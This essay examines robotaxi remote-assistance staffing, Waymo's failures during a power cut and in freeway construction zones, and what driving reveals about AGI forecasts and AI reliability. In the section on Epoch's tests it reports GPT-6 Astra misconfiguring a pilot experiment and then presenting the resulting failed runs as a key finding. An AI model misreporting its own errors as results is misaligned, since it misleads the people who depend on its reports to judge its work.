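In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time. They supported 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week, or one hour for roughly every 340 miles driven. A taxi driver who averages 17 miles an hour would need twenty hours to cover that distance.

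Remote assistance therefore takes about a twentieth of the labour of driving. Brooks mentions that the cars also need people to clean and charge them, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

The staffing figure limits the time people can spend helping much more tightly than it limits the number of requests. If each request takes s seconds and agents are busy for a fraction b of their time, the cars make one request every 340s/(3600b) miles. If agents were always busy with one-minute requests, the cars would make one every 5.7 miles. If agents were busy half the time, one-minute requests would come every 11 miles, fifteen-second requests every three miles and ten-minute requests every 113 miles. In January 2025 Brooks cited reports of help every one to two miles. At the 2026 staffing level, that rate would leave 11 to 21 seconds per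 request, with no idle time. That is enough to confirm that a light is out, but hardly enough to sort out a blocked street.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask how often their staff intervene. His office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven refused to disclose this. Tesla did say that its staff can take over a car remotely and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, while Waymo's assistants only give advice, which the car can reject.

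The missing figure for requests per mile matters because the crash record depends on both the software and the people who respond to its requests for help. The crash rate could be equally low whether requests per mile have fallen steadily as the fleet has grown or stayed level. A steady fall would mean the software is learning to handle edge cases, while a level rate would mean people are still handling them.

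Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car was apparently sensible to ask for help, so Waymo's trouble with school buses did not come only from software failing to recognise them.

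### Stopped cars and closed lanes

When a robotaxi detects that it can't proceed safely, it usually stops or pulls over and waits for help, so many edge cases end in a blocked street rather than a collision. Waymo's crash figures omit almost all of these blockages, because they include a stationary car only if something hits it.

Bystanders can keep failures out of the data too. In November 2025 Brooks was taking a delivery on the steep street where he lives, with a nine-foot load sticking out past the side of the FedEx truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed up. It tried twice more before it turned round and left, and he suspects a remote assistant had stepped in by then. He thought the car could have injured the FedEx driver, but it touched nothing, so there was no crash to report.

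The largest failure of this kind came on December 20, 2025, when a power cut spread across San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Brooks quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a person, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Cars stood at intersections until they received a response, and Waymo eventually suspended service in the area and directed the cars to park.

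A small remote staff can support a large fleet only if the cars get into trouble at different times. If 35 of the 70 assistants are busy on average and requests are independent, chance would usually move that number by only six or so either way, so someone would nearly always be free. A power cut makes the requests arrive together. Suppose that 800 cars, one estimate of the San Francisco fleet in August 2025, each reach a dark signal after every five minutes of driving and ask a question that takes a minute to answer. Even with no other work, the 70 assistants could answer only 70 questions a minute. Each car would get an answer about every eleven and a half minutes and would spend more than six of those minutes standing at the signal, whereas a taxi driver could decide what to do without waiting for an assistant.

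Shared software also means that one correction reaches every car. Waymo said it would give the whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. Brooks was uneasy that the company was solving the problem by removing a safety check. The cars still had trouble with crowds. Brooks reported that on July 4, 2026, Waymos caused hours-long traffic jams across the north side of San Francisco as people gathered to watch fireworks.

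Failures are more dangerous when the car does not detect them, because it keeps driving. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after the construction-zone incidents that led to its June recall. That recall covered nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Waymo updated the software, and Holt reported the return to freeways on July 29 in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

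Fourteen weeks later, on November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass a police roadblock protecting workers who were clearing debris. California banned Waymo's driverless freeway trips on November 11, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo suspended driverless passenger rides on freeways nationwide but kept testing there with trained staff behind the wheel.

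Roadworks are common, yet Waymo's problems with them recurred after a recall and a software update. That fits Koopman's account of a long tail, in which one familiar label covers many arrangements of cones, signs and closed lanes. It fits a badly designed fix equally well, and Waymo has not published enough about the incidents to tell which explanation is right. Stopping turns edge cases into traffic jams in a city, but it is a much less safe fallback on a freeway, where a stationary car in a moving lane is a serious hazard.

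The construction-zone incidents in the spring and on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have shown up in Waymo's comparison even if it had covered freeways. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show California that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Neither Waymo nor the state has given a date for lifting the ban.

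## From driverless cars to forecasts of AGI

Marcus drew his broadest conclusion from driverless cars in 2023, after learning how often call-centre staff were helping the robotaxis of Cruise, then a rival to Waymo. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, he wrote that if driving is this hard after so much data and more than $100 billion, hopes of AGI soon are "likely wildly unrealistic". He expected similar disappointments in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make things up and handle unusual cases badly, so he thought they would need human supervision for a very long time.

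Marcus assumes here, without saying so, that driving is easier than AGI, that unreliability will hold up other work as it held up driving, and that the delay in one technology is a good guide to the delay in another.

Marcus was also too pessimistic about driverless cars. He expected people to regard the industry within a few years as "an epic fail", and he doubted that remote assistance could work on public roads in the long run. Waymo has since grown to 15 cities or metropolitan areas. Marcus can still reply that remotely assisted driving is not true autonomy and has "literally nothing to do with AGI", but that standard requires a car that never needs help, and employers don't require that of people.

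### Driving compared with knowledge work

If AGI has to do everything people can do, including driving, it can't arrive before software that drives as well as people do. Many forecasts use a narrower definition. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, which software could achieve without driving a car.

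Driving may not be the easier of the two. People evolved to perceive their surroundings and react quickly, so these abilities feel effortless, but engineers have often found them harder to build than abstract reasoning. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. A car's software also has to run on a computer in the car and respond in a fraction of a second, while a model working on a mathematics problem can use a data centre for hours.

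The results of 2026 fit the paradox. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98 percent on tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and helped solve long-open problems. Hardly anyone can do that. Yet before Waymo's November recall, some of its cars had failed to stay stopped when a police officer held up a hand, which almost any driver can do. AI therefore does not have to master driving before it can do harder intellectual work.

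Such uneven abilities also make it hard to say when AGI has arrived. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### Christiano's lost bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lost money betting on driverless cars but still rejects most of Marcus's inference. In early 2016, he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed. When he conceded in July 2023, he thought he should have put the chance at 30 to 40 percent instead of 60, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60.

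Christiano accepted that there is a large gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". He thought it was much larger than academic test scores suggest, and he expected to find it throughout machine learning. But he considered driving a poor basis for generalizing about reliability, because it depends unusually heavily on avoiding mistakes in rare dangerous moments. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests and think about their code before anyone uses it. After weighing all this, he gave a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts.

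He also made a new forecast of when members of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. His median was about two and a half years, or around January 2026. Waymo passed ten cities later that year, so he was too optimistic by less than a year, which is a good result given that he said he knew only what companies had announced. For a stricter version that also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, his median was three and a half years, or January 2027.

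His original bet gives a rough idea of how long AGI might be delayed. The ten cities took about ten years instead of seven, or 1.4 times as long. If a 2026 forecast of AGI by 2031 is wrong by the same proportion, AGI will arrive in 2033. Ford's error was larger, since it promised a high-volume driverless car within five years and had not delivered one after ten. An error on that scale would move 2031 to 2036 or later. There is no strong reason to expect the same proportions in a different field, but even these delays would not make AGI a remote prospect.

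### Work that people or software can check

Unreliability matters much less if someone can catch a mistake before it does harm. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an AI system gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. To finish the job 99 percent of the time, the system could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

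Suppose a system solves a problem only half the time, but a perfect checker rejects every wrong answer. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.5^10, so the system succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Small changes in these conditions make a large difference to that success rate.

| Conditions | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 steps at 99% each, with no checking | 37% |
| The same steps, with a perfect check and one retry at each | 99% |
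| Up to ten attempts at 50% each, with a perfect checker | 99.9% |
| The same attempts, with a checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten | 91% |
| Ten attempts and a perfect checker, but half the problems are always beyond the system | 50% |

The bottom row matters most for edge cases. A system that solves half of all problems may have an even chance on each, or it may always solve one half and never the other. Retrying works very well in the first case but is useless on problems the system can never solve. If Marcus is right about learning from examples, unfamiliar problems will often be ones it can never solve, and checking will not produce an answer.

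Software can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. Programmers can run tests, though these catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. A car in traffic has no equivalent check, because it can't undo a collision.

### Office work in late 2026

AI companies have also found it easier to train models on tasks where software can check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

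In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its staff's tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

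In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Catching the error required understanding what the experiment was for, so a checker that looked only for a completed experiment and a clear conclusion would have missed it.

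Epoch tested six models again in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard a paying client would accept. The best system completed 2.5 percent of projects to that standard when the index came out and 15.8 percent by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

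These results support Marcus's view that impressive test scores overstate what AI can do without supervision. They give weaker support to the prediction of a long delay, because AI's success rate on freelance work rose sixfold and AI is already good enough to use for some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues say Epoch now partly automates that step.

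### The march of nines

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes the best-known measure of how quickly models are improving. This measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is how long a person would take to do software tasks that an AI has a 50 percent chance of completing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours.

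The horizon is much shorter if the user needs more reliability. METR's figures for GPT-5 in 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's standard method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the odds of success p/(1 − p) equal (h/t)^b, where t is the task's length and h is the 50 percent horizon. GPT-5's two figures give b ≈ 0.81, and extrapolating to 99 percent success gives a horizon of about half a minute.

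In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy called slow progress in reliability a "march of nines". A demo that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, and he said each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He expected AGI to take roughly a decade, which puts him between Marcus and the people who expect it within a year or two. He also thought production software resembles driving more than casual programming does, because one mistake can create a security hole. This qualifies Christiano's argument, since engineers can check their code and still miss a serious flaw.

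Even if each nine of reliability takes equal work, it need not take the ten years that Brooks's rule gives for robots. On GPT-5's curve, going from 99 to 99.9 percent shortens the horizon by a factor of 17, which about four doublings would make up for. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, so that nine would take about 16 months. At the slower pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, it would take a little over two years.

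That calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so the true curve is less smooth than the formula. Even with a perfect score on 228 tasks, a failure rate of 1.3 percent would remain plausible, which is too high to confirm 99.9 percent reliability. The pace of progress is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

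Real work may be much harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's method with OpenAI and Google data on their internal use of AI. For the same models at 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. But a gap this large is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

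### AI that speeds up AI research

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that AI could change the pace of its own development before it is reliable everywhere. Its contributors all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study, also from November, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

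If this is right, AI researchers could automate much of their own work while driverless cars still struggle with roadworks, and the automated researchers could then work on reliability. Research tolerates failure better than driving does. A failed experiment wastes time and computing power, but a laboratory can run a thousand experiments and keep the best one, provided it can tell which is best.

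How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose AI does a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. If AI does half the work instantly, research only doubles in speed, because people still have to do the other half. If AI does 90 percent of it instantly, research goes ten times as fast.

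METR has begun to test AI on the work that is hardest to hand over to it, with the latest results published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models' judgement is currently a bottleneck, but it is improving too.

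Alexander considers the effect of AI on AI research one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast. He writes that this effect could fizzle out for lack of computing power, or that progress could become extremely fast.

### When AI can do a job and when it does

Robotaxis were late partly because the cars weren't good enough and partly because a company with good cars still needs years to get approval and start service in new cities. Only the first kind of delay is directly relevant to when AGI will exist.

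On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates separately when AGI will arrive and how long it will take to spread into jobs. He gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and gives a 25 percent chance that it will be under three years and a 50 percent chance of under ten. After personal computers became invaluable for most jobs, they took about 20 years to spread to them, but AI could do much of the work of installing itself and training staff. Alexander thinks regulation is the strongest reason to expect a long gap, though he notes that it delayed even Waymo by only about five years.

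In the AI and robotics part of his 2018 predictions, Brooks often gave one date for a laboratory demo and a later one for a product.

| Event | Lab demo, not before | Product, not before |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | 2023 | 2025 |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | 2025 | 2028 |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | 2030 if expensive, 2035 if affordable |

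The gap is two years for the conversational agent and nine for an affordable household robot. Brooks's dates therefore give little reason to expect software for office work to spread as slowly as machines that move among people. His caution about robots has held up well. He wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could cope with real homes, or given a plausible demo of one carrying packages indoors.

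Brooks gave no date for AGI. His closest predictions are for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, no earlier than 2048, and for one that understands people as a six-year-old does, which he did not expect before 2050. AI that did most office work would not make either prediction wrong, so Brooks and Alexander could both turn out to be right.

### Marcus in 2026

Marcus still thinks the short timelines for AGI are wrong. On August 31, 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus replied that Musk had made much the same prediction in 2024, with 2025 as the date. Both times, Marcus offered to bet a million dollars, and Musk did not respond. Marcus wrote that machines still struggle with many things that smart people can usually do, such as not making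 things up.

At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The bet covers ten tasks, some that ordinary people can do and others that only exceptional people can. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. He had a stake in the count, did not go through the tasks one by one, and was writing before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Even if Marcus wins, AI might still be able to do most knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2027, because few of those jobs require exceptional ability.

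In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus wrote that machines are not yet superintelligent but presumably will be one day.

In his reply to Musk, Marcus used driverless cars as evidence about Musk's forecasting rather than about the technology. Musk had confidently predicted them for a decade and kept moving the date, and Marcus faulted journalists for reporting each new prediction without mentioning the earlier ones. This argument is sounder than Marcus's 2023 inference because it doesn't require driving and AGI to be alike. But it is no reason to discount forecasters with better records, or those who, like Christiano, have already adjusted their forecasts for what happened with cars.
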